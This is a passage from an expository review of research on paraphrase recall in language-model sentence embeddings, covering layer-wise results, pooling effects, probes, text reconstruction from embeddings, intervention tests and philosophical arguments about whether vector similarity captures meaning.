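and chooses the token whose starting vector has the highest cosine with $z$. The model itself stays fixed, and the researchers train only $W$ and $b$, using text from Wikipedia.

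The probe recovered tokens very well in the earliest layers and least well around mid-depth. Its accuracy then partly improved before falling again near the output. The triplet failures were therefore most common roughly where individual tokens were hardest to recover. The researchers conclude that the model passes through a stage where its vectors represent both wording and meaning poorly.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the probe shows. The probe can use any direction of the hidden state to recover a token, while the triplet test uses distances between whole sentence vectors. Word information could be hard to recover token by token and still have a large effect on those distances. The result still rules out a simple account in which the vectors steadily lose information about wording as meaning becomes dominant.

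The dip also appeared in some other tests. The researchers tested each layer on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a widely used collection for evaluating embeddings. Scores on classification, search, similarity ratings and pair comparison fell in the middle layers and then rose, usually peaking in the last few layers but not always in the final one. Scores on clustering and reranking (reordering a short list of search results) did not dip. In Gemma 3, a probe for which sense of an ambiguous word was used also did worse in the middle layers.

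### The claim that middle layers are best

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for middle layers in *Layer by Layer*. They tested every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks, including similarity ratings, clustering and finding duplicate questions. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

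The finding that "some intermediate layer" beats the last one is weaker than it sounds. If 25 layers were equally good and only noise separated their scores, the last layer would score highest in 4% of tasks, and an intermediate layer would beat it in the other 96%. But noise is a poor explanation for a gain of 16%, and other work has also found large gains. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated the 32 tasks with larger models in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Scores peaked between 25% and 75% of the models' depth, where they were 10% to 20% higher than in early or late layers.

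Both papers connect these scores to compression, meaning that the token vectors of a text concentrate along a few directions. They measure it with an entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction $j$. A low $H$ means strong compression. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters.

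The work of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggests a less impressive explanation for the low entropy. In the middle layers of many models, the vector of the special token that opens a text becomes thousands of times longer than before. Suppose this vector has length 1,000 and nine other tokens have length 1. The opening token then accounts for 99.999% of the total squared length, and $H$ is almost zero whatever the other nine vectors contain. When the researchers blocked the process that lengthens this vector in Llama 3, the compression disappeared. This shows what causes the compression, but not that compression improves sentence vectors. Rizwan and colleagues found their dip at roughly the depth where entropy was lowest, although *Layer by Layer* suggests that vectors should be strongest there.

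Translation search provides evidence closer to paraphrase recall. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on 1,190 language pairs, counting each direction separately. Search accuracy peaked in the middle layers of both models, although average accuracy stayed below 50%. This test counts successful searches, so the middle-layer peak isn't just a product of comparing neighbourhoods.

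### What could reconcile the results

None of the studies favours the final layer, and the similarity that Acevedo and colleagues measured in DeepSeek-V3 stayed high well past the middle. The studies disagree mainly about whether results peak or dip in the middle layers. The table compares some of the results, including one from *ReverseEOL* (2026), which used prompts to obtain vectors from Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2. The rows for Rizwan and colleagues cover only ordinary language models.

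| Test | Sentence vector | Near misses | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acevedo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7b | Mean of last three tokens | No | Central |
| Acevedo and colleagues, Gemma3-12b | Mean of last three tokens | No | Early, before a deep dip |
| Rizwan and colleagues, triplets | Mean of all tokens | Yes | Late, after a dip |
| Rizwan and colleagues, MTEB | Mean of all tokens | Mostly no | Last few, usually after a dip |
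| *ReverseEOL*, similarity ratings | Last token after a prompt | No | Second to last, or close to it |

Near-miss distractors may explain some of the disagreement about the middle layers, but not all of it. A vector that reflects only the topic would do well among unrelated sentences and badly on triplets, so the middle layers could look strong in one test and weak in the other. However, the similarity curve of Gemma3-12b fell to its lowest point after an early peak even though the sentences were unrelated. Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip in the same model. The two MTEB studies disagree too, although they share at least ten tasks. Near misses may deepen a dip or move the best layer, but no one has compared both kinds of pool on the same sentences, layer by layer.

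**Model family** is the explanation with the most direct support. Acevedo and colleagues applied the same measure to the same sentences in three models, and only Gemma had the deep dip. This comparison doesn't show which feature of Gemma is responsible. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can also affect how results vary by layer. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared models whose tokenizers had vocabularies of the same size but covered different numbers of languages. Translations matched much better in layers 0 to 8 when the tokenizer covered fewer languages, but matched well in layers 9 to 15 with either tokenizer.

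The effect of **pooling** is only partly known. Rizwan and colleagues saw a clearer dip with the mean than with the last token, so the pooling rule changes the curve. Acevedo and colleagues found similar patterns with averaging, concatenation and, in an informal trial, the last token, which gave a weaker signal. Neither comparison tests averaging every token against averaging only the last three.

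That difference could be important because of the very long opening vector. Let $b$ be this vector and $a_2, \dots, a_T$ the others. Their mean is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,(b + a_2 + \dots + a_T)$$

Dividing by $T$ changes the mean's length but not its direction, so the cosine depends only on the sum in brackets. When $b$ is huge, all the sums point in nearly the same direction, and the small differences between them depend partly on how many tokens were added. Two sentences can therefore be close together just because they have the same number of tokens. In the motorcycle triplet, the query and the distractor both have eight words and the paraphrase has six, which would favour the distractor.

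This could produce a dip in the middle layers if the average includes the opening token. Averaging the last three tokens would normally leave it out, and Acevedo and colleagues also clip extreme values. The explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, since the opening token's vector usually becomes long well before 40% of depth, and Gemma3-12b also dipped with three-token averages. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that this model has smaller but still extremely large values without the opening token. It is unknown whether they cause its dip.

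The result also depends on the measure, and two measures can move in opposite directions. When Acevedo and colleagues removed the component that reflects grammar from DeepSeek-V3's vectors, the neighbourhood similarity of paraphrases fell, especially in the central layers, while recall at 3 rose from 85% to 90%. The comparison is imperfect because the recall figures come from the best layer in each condition, but it is a good reason not to treat the similarity curve as a recall curve.

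The best layer can depend on both how the sentence vector is made and how it is scored. In Qwen2-7b, paraphrase neighbourhoods matched best in the inner layers, but when the vector was made with a prompt and scored against human similarity ratings, the second-to-last layer was the best or nearly so. The two tests also used different sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

### An experiment that would decide

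A decisive experiment would use the same models and sentences throughout, with both kinds of pool and both measures. Gemma3-12b, Qwen2-7b and Llama 3.2 would be good choices because they cover models with and without a reported dip. Each test item would need four sentences:

| Sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Query | The snake bites the tiger. |
| Paraphrase | A tiger is being bitten by a serpent. |
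| Altered query | The tiger bites the snake. |
| Paraphrase of the altered query | A snake is being bitten by a tiger. |

The researcher would compute recall at 1 at every layer, first with only the paraphrases of unrelated queries as distractors, then with the altered query added. They would compute neighbourhood similarity from the same vectors. To separate the effect of pooling, they would repeat these measurements with the mean of all tokens, the mean without the first token, the mean of the last three tokens, and the last token alone.

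If near misses cause the dip, it should appear only after the altered queries are added to the pool. If the opening token causes it, the dip should disappear when that token is left out. If Gemma still shows the dip with every pool and pooling rule, the cause is probably the model. If recall and neighbourhood similarity peak at different layers on the same unrelated sentences, the choice of measure explains at least part of the disagreement.

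Near misses can make it easier to score well on the neighbourhood measure. Suppose the altered queries join the original set and their paraphrases join the paraphrase set. Vectors that don't encode who bites whom will place the two snake sentences next to each other in both sets. Their neighbourhoods then match, which raises the similarity, while recall falls because the vectors don't distinguish the two sentences. The main neighbourhood curve should therefore use only the unrelated sentences.

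The experiment would be easy to run, because Acevedo and colleagues have published their code and sentences, and computing one similarity curve takes them a minute or two. Preparing the altered queries and their paraphrases would take more work, since people would have to check that each edit changes the meaning.

### Choosing a layer without using the test data

Many papers report only the best layer's score. If researchers choose that layer using the test sentences, the score is biased upward, because that layer scored highest partly by chance.

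Suppose 30 layers all have a true recall of 50%, and their errors are independent. With 100 queries, the highest of the 30 scores will average about 60%. With 2,000 queries, it will average about 52%. Neighbouring layers usually succeed and fail on many of the same queries, so the real bias from picking the best layer is smaller. The 85% that Acevedo and colleagues report is probably not inflated much either, since they used well over a thousand sentences. The bias matters more in small tests and in comparisons between models, where a model with more layers has more chances of a lucky score.

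Researchers should choose the layer on one set of sentences and report its score on another. Zhang and colleagues did this for their embedding method, choosing layers on datasets that didn't overlap with the final tests. They found that the best layer varied from task to task, though usually within a fairly narrow range. Related sentences, such as the 25 CounterFact triplets built from one statement, have to stay in the same set.

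Testing the chosen layer on a separate set of sentences keeps lucky selection from inflating its score, but a layer chosen using unrelated sentences as distractors may still do poorly when the distractors are near misses. The selection set should therefore contain the same kinds of distractor as the final test. A researcher who wants to say where in the model paraphrases get similar embeddings should publish the score and its uncertainty at every layer, because a half-point difference between two layers isn't enough to locate a peak.

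## What a high or low score establishes about meaning

Researchers often summarize a high paraphrase-recall score by saying that the model "encodes meaning", which can refer to at least four claims. The table states each claim for one piece of information, who bites whom.

| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| The vector contains the information | Sentences that differ in who bites whom never have the same vector |
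| A simple readout can extract it | A linear rule can work out from the vector who does the biting |
| Distance reflects it | Sentences that agree on who bites whom lie closer together than sentences that disagree |
| The model uses it | Changing this information in the hidden states changes what the model writes |

Paraphrase recall directly tests whether distance between embeddings reflects the information. A score well above chance also means that the vectors contain whatever distinguishes the paraphrases from the distractors, because the cosines are computed only from the vectors. A simple readout can extract it, since comparing cosines is one. But the paraphrases may differ from the distractors only in a name or a topic.

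A low score doesn't show that the embeddings lack information about meaning. A vector can contain information that hardly affects its distance from other vectors, even if a simple rule can extract it. It can also contain information that no simple rule extracts.

Paraphrase recall does not show whether the model uses the information in an embedding. With mean pooling, for instance, the researcher averages the hidden states after the model has produced them, so the model never uses the vector that the test scores.

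The claim that the vector contains the meaning is weak. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that language models give different inputs different hidden states. If the state determines the sentence, it also determines whatever the sentence means. But so does a list of numbers encoding the sentence's letters, and nobody would call that list a representation of meaning. The more interesting claims are about how easily the information can be extracted and how the model uses it.

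### A low score when the meaning is there

In the following invented example, each vector has four entries. The first two record who bites whom. The last two, which are ten times as large, record whether the sentence is active or passive.

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with query | Cosine from the first two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snake bites the tiger (query) | (1, 0, 10, 0) | | |
| A tiger is being bitten by a serpent (paraphrase) | (1, 0, 0, 10) | 0.01 | 1 |
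| The tiger bites the snake | (0, 1, 10, 0) | 0.99 | 0 |
| A snake is being bitten by a tiger | (0, 1, 0, 10) | 0 | 0 |

The first two entries correctly encode the biter in every sentence, but whichever of the four sentences is the query, the closest candidate has the opposite meaning. Recall at 1 is therefore 0%, compared with 33% for a random ranking. It rises to 100% if the researcher drops the last two entries.

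More generally, suppose the relevant part of every vector has length 1 and the irrelevant part has length $R$. If $c_m$ is the cosine between two sentences' relevant parts and $c_s$ is the cosine between their irrelevant parts, then

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{c_m + R^2 c_s}{1 + R^2}$$

With $R = 10$, the relevant part has a weight of about 1%. A distractor with $c_m = 0$ outranks a perfect paraphrase with $c_m = 1$ whenever its $c_s$ is more than 0.01 higher.

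Subtracting the overall mean doesn't help in the snake example, where the paraphrase then has a cosine of −0.98 and the reversed sentence has 0.98. Subtracting the active mean from the active sentences and the passive mean from the passive ones would fix the problem, but only because the researcher already knows which difference to ignore.

*Lost in State Space* (2026) tested sentence vectors that may have this problem. They came from Mamba, a language model that reads text by updating a running state. The average cosine between sentence vectors was above 0.996, and the cosines' correlation with human similarity ratings was at most 0.32, compared with 0.65 for averaged vectors from RoBERTa. The paper attributes the low correlation to the vectors crowding into nearly the same direction. But we can't tell from these figures whether Mamba's vectors lack information about similarity or contain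 information that the cosine doesn't capture. Finding out requires a readout that can learn which parts of the vector to ignore.

### What learned readouts recover

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, trained such a readout. They left the language models unchanged and learned a matrix $M$ that shortens each sentence vector $r$. The distance between two sentences is then

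$$\|M r_i - M r_j\|$$

and training adjusts $M$ until these distances match human similarity ratings as closely as possible. The table shows the best correlation with the ratings among the layers they list.

| Model | Original vectors | After projection | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.58 | 0.71 | 64 of 1,024 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.58 | 0.77 | 64 of 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.35 | 0.57 | 16 of 1,280 |
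| Llama 7B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 16 of 4,096 |
| OPT 30B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 8 of 7,168 |

Every model's vectors contained information about similarity that plain distance did not reflect. The three models that read from left to right needed projections of only 8 or 16 numbers, which is consistent with the relevant information occupying a small part of a large vector. Wider projections did worse, though this may be because a matrix with millions of parameters overfits a small dataset. The figures are slightly inflated because they come from the combination of layer and projection size that scored best on the test data.

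Two results from 2026 show that the size of the improvement depends on the task. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models 30 personas and tried to identify the persona from a single hidden state. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
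|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Same, using 10 learned directions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Same, using the 10 directions of greatest variation | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |

The directions along which the vectors vary most were poor indicators of the persona, as the large entries were of meaning in the snake example. Centring didn't close the gap either. However, a persona is not a sentence's meaning, and when Sun and colleagues tried to recognise the sentiment of single sentences, using the learned directions improved results slightly for one model and worsened them for the other two. Paraphrase tests also use single sentences, so we can't assume that a low recall score hides a gap as large as the one for personas.

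In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains on a task closer to paraphrase search. They used Llama 3 models to rank stories by whether they illustrate the same proverb as a given story. Ranking by cosine similarity scored 0.324 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best learned ranker scored 0.351. The hidden states may contain little about the stories' shared structure, or the small rankers may have been unable to extract it.

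A readout can also succeed by learning to ignore part of the meaning. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) describes a memory system that has to identify what a question asks about. A learned projection raised its accuracy on this task from 50% to 99.7%. The projection was trained to place "Where does my wife live?" close to "Where does my brother live?" because both ask for a city. That is right for this system, but a paraphrase test would count the second question as a near miss, not a paraphrase.

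Training on several definitions of similarity doesn't necessarily produce finer distinctions. In *From Semantics to Style*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained separate linear readouts for 21 datasets on a fixed embedding model. With a BERT-based model, the scores from any two readouts trained on similarity ratings or paraphrase labels had a correlation above 0.9, even though the datasets define sameness differently. One collects interchangeable film dialogue, and another technical questions that have the same answer. Yamauchi and Aizawa suggest that some readouts learned only a general notion of similarity because they couldn't learn what was specific to their own dataset.

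A low recall score may mean that the embeddings lack the information needed to identify paraphrases, or that cosine similarity doesn't detect it. Testing a learned readout can help distinguish these explanations. If a readout trained on other sentences finds the paraphrases, cosine similarity was the problem. If it fails, the information may be absent or just harder to extract, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. Reweighting embedding entries for negation improved results, which fits the explanation that cosine similarity was the problem, although many errors remained.

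### A high score from topic and names alone

A vector can pass the test while leaving out most of a sentence's meaning. Suppose a vector has 70 entries, one for each of 20 topics and 50 people. A sentence gets a 1 for its topic, a 1 for the person it names, and zeros everywhere else. "Ann Lee's doctor advised against the operation" and its paraphrase, "Ann Lee's physician told her not to have surgery", then get the same vector, with a 1 for medicine and a 1 for Ann Lee.

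The paraphrase has a cosine of 1 with the query. A sentence about another person's health or about Ann Lee's taxes has a cosine of 0.5, and a sentence about somebody else's taxes has a cosine of 0. If the pool has one candidate for each of the 1,000 combinations of topic and person, recall at 1 is 100%. The vectors contain only the roughly 10 bits of information that this score demonstrates.

These vectors can't distinguish the query from any of the following sentences:

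- Ann Lee's doctor advised the operation.
- Ann Lee advised her doctor against the operation.
- Ann Lee's doctor never advised against the operation.

Adding all three sentences to the pool creates a four-way tie with the paraphrase and reduces recall to 25%. Adding a million sentences about other people instead would leave recall at 100%. So a high score, even with a large pool, doesn't show that the embeddings capture more than topic and name unless some sentences in the pool share both with the paraphrase but differ in meaning.

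Such vectors would also pass many of the CounterFact triplets, in which the distractor names a different person. They would fail on the parked motorcycle example, because swapping "inside" and "outside" changes neither the topic nor a name. An embedding model that is nearly perfect on CounterFact but does poorly on changed relations behaves somewhat like these vectors, although real embeddings clearly contain more than topics and names.

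### What other tests can add

Other tests of a model's vectors have different blind spots.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase recall | Distance reflects whatever separates the pool | Information with little effect on the cosine |
| Linear probe with a control task | A simple rule can extract one chosen property | Properties that nobody labelled, or that need a more complex rule |
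| Correlation with human ratings | Distance broadly follows people's judgements | Differences that the raters were not asked to weigh |
| Reconstructing the text | The vector contains the wording | Whether sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors |
| Altering the hidden states | The model uses what the researcher altered | Information that the model also stores elsewhere |

**Linear probes** can test a specific difference, such as who bites whom, even when it has almost no effect on distance. The risk is that the probe learns the task from its training examples without relying on anything the model has organised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and computes

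$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

If the two accuracies are similar, the probe's success says little about the vector.

The control can change how we interpret a high score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes to predict an object's colour and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. In six models, the probes succeeded at least 82% of the time, but the control probes did as well or better. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by listing common ones without using the vector. On a task about broader categories, the same check gave a clear positive result for two Gemma models, where the real probes succeeded at least 93% of the time and the controls at most 20%.

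Random labels don't rule out every shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among hidden states from the same position in a chain of reasoning, to make sure that its probes weren't just detecting position. Labels for a paraphrase probe could likewise be shuffled only among pairs with the same length and word overlap.

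**Human similarity ratings** cover many kinds of difference at once, but what they measure varies by dataset. Yamauchi and Aizawa point out that some recent datasets ask how related two sentences are. In such a dataset, a sentence about a lemon tree beside a house is close to one about a boy reading under the tree, although neither paraphrases the other. Shared words can inflate the correlation between embedding similarity and human ratings, just as they inflate recall. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020) therefore tested two-word phrases on versions of its datasets in which word overlap did not predict similarity.

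**Text reconstruction** tests what an embedding contains by trying to recover the original text from it. In vec2text, one model predicts the text from its embedding, and a second revises the prediction after comparing its embedding with the original. In 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer embedding models with at most five revisions. For texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. The two studies used different texts and settings, so the lower figures don't show that newer embeddings reveal less.

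An attacker who has a hidden state for every token can recover even more. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered the content words almost perfectly from GPT-2's last layer. Most of the errors were in common function words, which can carry a lot of the meaning, as "from" and "to" do in a sentence about a flight.

A single hidden state gives a less complete reconstruction, which preserves the topic much better than the exact words. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to pass the last token's hidden state to a second language model, which wrote out the text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered roughly half of the words, but its ratings for topic averaged 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1 at the best layer of each model. Performance fell sharply when they paired the hidden states with unrelated texts, so the second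 model wasn't just inventing plausible sentences.

One passage introduced the 18 films submitted for best foreign-language film at the 37th Academy Awards. The reconstruction changed the numbers to 14 films and the 80th Academy Awards. It would be an excellent match if the other sentences in the pool were unrelated, but wrong if the pool included versions of the passage with different numbers. The hidden state may still have contained the correct numbers, since a failed reconstruction shows only that this method couldn't extract them.

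*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) found that much less text could be recovered when passages were longer. The table gives the share of tokens that a trained decoder recovered from a single vector representing a 512-token passage. Each range covers two small model designs.

| How the model was trained | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Not trained | 4.7% |
| To predict the next token | 5.0–5.5% |
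| To predict the next token, then for search | 5.3–5.5% |
| To reproduce its input | 33.5–77.0% |

This is compatible with the proof that different inputs have different hidden states. Badger allowed about 24 hours of computing on a current graphics processor to find each decoder, and two vectors can differ in ways that are too hard to exploit within that limit. The table also gives a reason not to substitute reconstruction for recall. Training for search arranges vectors by relevance, but the text was hardly more recoverable from them than from an untrained model's vectors. Conversely, the list of letter codes allows perfect reconstruction but would be useless for finding paraphrases.

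### Testing whether the model uses the information

**Intervention** is the only one of these tests that addresses whether the model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher changes a hidden state while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as expected. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites two earlier findings that explain why a probe is not enough. Probes can accurately extract properties that a model doesn't need for its task, and removing information from the hidden states can distinguish what the model uses from what a probe can merely find.

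A researcher could have a model read "The snake bites the tiger" and then answer "Who was bitten?" They could replace the sentence's hidden states with those of its paraphrase, then with those of "The tiger bites the snake". If the answer stays the same after the first replacement and changes after the second, the model uses something that the sentence and its paraphrase share and the reversed sentence lacks. Removing the average of a sentence's translations lowered paraphrase recall in DeepSeek-V3, but that experiment doesn't show whether the model uses what paraphrases share, because it measured distances between vectors and not the model's answers.

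A negative result is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information encoded there. The model may also store that information along other directions, where a probe retrained after the removal could find it. A large change in the output can mislead too, since damaging a hidden state may disrupt much more than the property being tested.

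Prompting a model seems to be an easier way to test whether it uses the information in its hidden states. McGovern and colleagues tested both prompting and trained rankers on parallel phrases in Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". Rankers trained on Llama 3's hidden states scored up to 0.93, but the same family of models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted to rate the phrases. The hidden states therefore appear to contain information that the models don't use when prompted.

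Position in the text is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Parallel phrases usually stand next to each other, and ranking candidates by their distance in the text scored 0.98, better than the hidden states did. The prompts listed the candidates in shuffled order to remove that clue, but the hidden states came from the original text and may have reflected position, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

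### Consequences in summary scoring and model editing

If similar wording makes vectors similar, systems that rely on those vectors should make errors as a result. Rizwan and colleagues looked for such errors in two applications.

The first was the automatic scoring of summaries, where, as mentioned earlier, BERTScore had a 64% failure rate on word-matched distractors. The distractors also scored higher on average than the real summaries, 0.691 against 0.649. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article, had a 20% failure rate. The scoring method therefore greatly affects the failure rate, but even a method that compares no vectors can reward copied words.

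The second application was model editing, which changes a fact in a model's weights without retraining the model. An edit about one city's twin, for example, should not change the model's answers about other cities. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 (8B) and compared its predictions on unrelated prompts before and after. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edit and for 49.3% of those worded differently, so similar wording made the damage only somewhat worse.

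Neither result shows that paraphrase recall predicts how well a model will do in these applications. BERTScore compares individual tokens, not sentence vectors, and the researchers ran it with DeBERTa, which they didn't include in their triplet test. The edited Llama 3 model wasn't in that test either. More importantly, each experiment used one model per method, so the researchers couldn't check whether models with higher recall make fewer errors.

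A proper validation would measure recall in a dozen or more models, then edit those models and check whether similar wording causes fewer problems in the ones with higher recall. Chen and colleagues did something like this for xSIM++ by comparing encoders' scores with the quality of the resulting translations. Until someone does it for summary scoring or editing, the experiments of Rizwan and colleagues are evidence that wording causes problems in both, but not that a recall score predicts how severe those problems will be.

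### Whether matching paraphrases is enough for meaning

Some philosophers would deny that a model's vectors carry meaning even if the model passed every test so far, including recall against carefully chosen near misses. They would object that the tests only relate sentences to other sentences.

Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, objected to explaining meaning by translating sentences into a code of "semantic markers", as some linguists did. He called the code Markerese and argued that someone could know a sentence's Markerese translation without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true. In his words, "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." A sentence vector seems to be the same kind of translation, with numbers in place of markers.

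A language could be just like English except that "snake" and "serpent" mean tiger, while "tiger" means snake. In that language, "The snake bites the tiger" and "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" would still be paraphrases, but both would describe a tiger biting a snake. If the vectors stayed the same, the recall score would too, so paraphrase recall can't show which animal a word stands for.

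Lewis's argument, however, is about what meanings are, and he treats the psychology of language users as a separate topic. A researcher can accept his argument and still make the more modest claim that a model gives similar vectors to sentences that are true in the same situations. Near-miss distractors test this claim, since "The tiger bites the snake" is true in different situations from the query.

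Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, raise a problem for the modest claim as well. They respond to the philosopher Paul Churchland's proposal to explain sameness of meaning by similarity between states of a neural network. They object that things are always similar in some respect, and that the respect matters. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Likewise, we can't tell from a cosine of 0.95 whether two sentences differ only in style or in whether someone is alive or dead. Choosing the distractors only partly answers this objection, by showing which differences outweigh which others.

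The dispute over language models is mostly about reference, the connection between words and things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes a representation of "dog" that connects to actual dogs from one that connects to other representations, such as those of "pet" and "furry". Paraphrase recall can provide evidence only about connections between representations. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that these connections are not enough, because models train only on linguistic form and meaning can't be learned from form alone. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) notes that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. On that definition, similar vectors for paraphrases could at most reflect that people use both sentences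 with the same intention.

People can refer to things they have never encountered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the mathematician Peano, whom we can refer to because we belong to a community with a history of using his name. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in a similar way from the people who wrote their training text, so a model might refer to apples without having seen or tasted one. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) compares the sceptics' picture of a model's output to figures that ants accidentally trace in the sand. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference depends on the history of how people have used the words and not on how the vectors are arranged, so neither a high nor a low recall score bears on it.

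Others deny that meaning needs such a connection. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) calls referential grounding a myth and compares it to putting a real cat into every dictionary that defines "cat". Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which seems plausible for "justice" or "prime number". In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

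Paraphrase recall is most relevant on Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning depends on relations between representations. But it measures only one such relation, the one between a sentence and its paraphrase. "The snake bites the tiger" also implies that an animal bites the tiger, makes it likely that the tiger is hurt, and leaves open whether the snake survives. A model could place every sentence next to its paraphrase without representing any of these connections.
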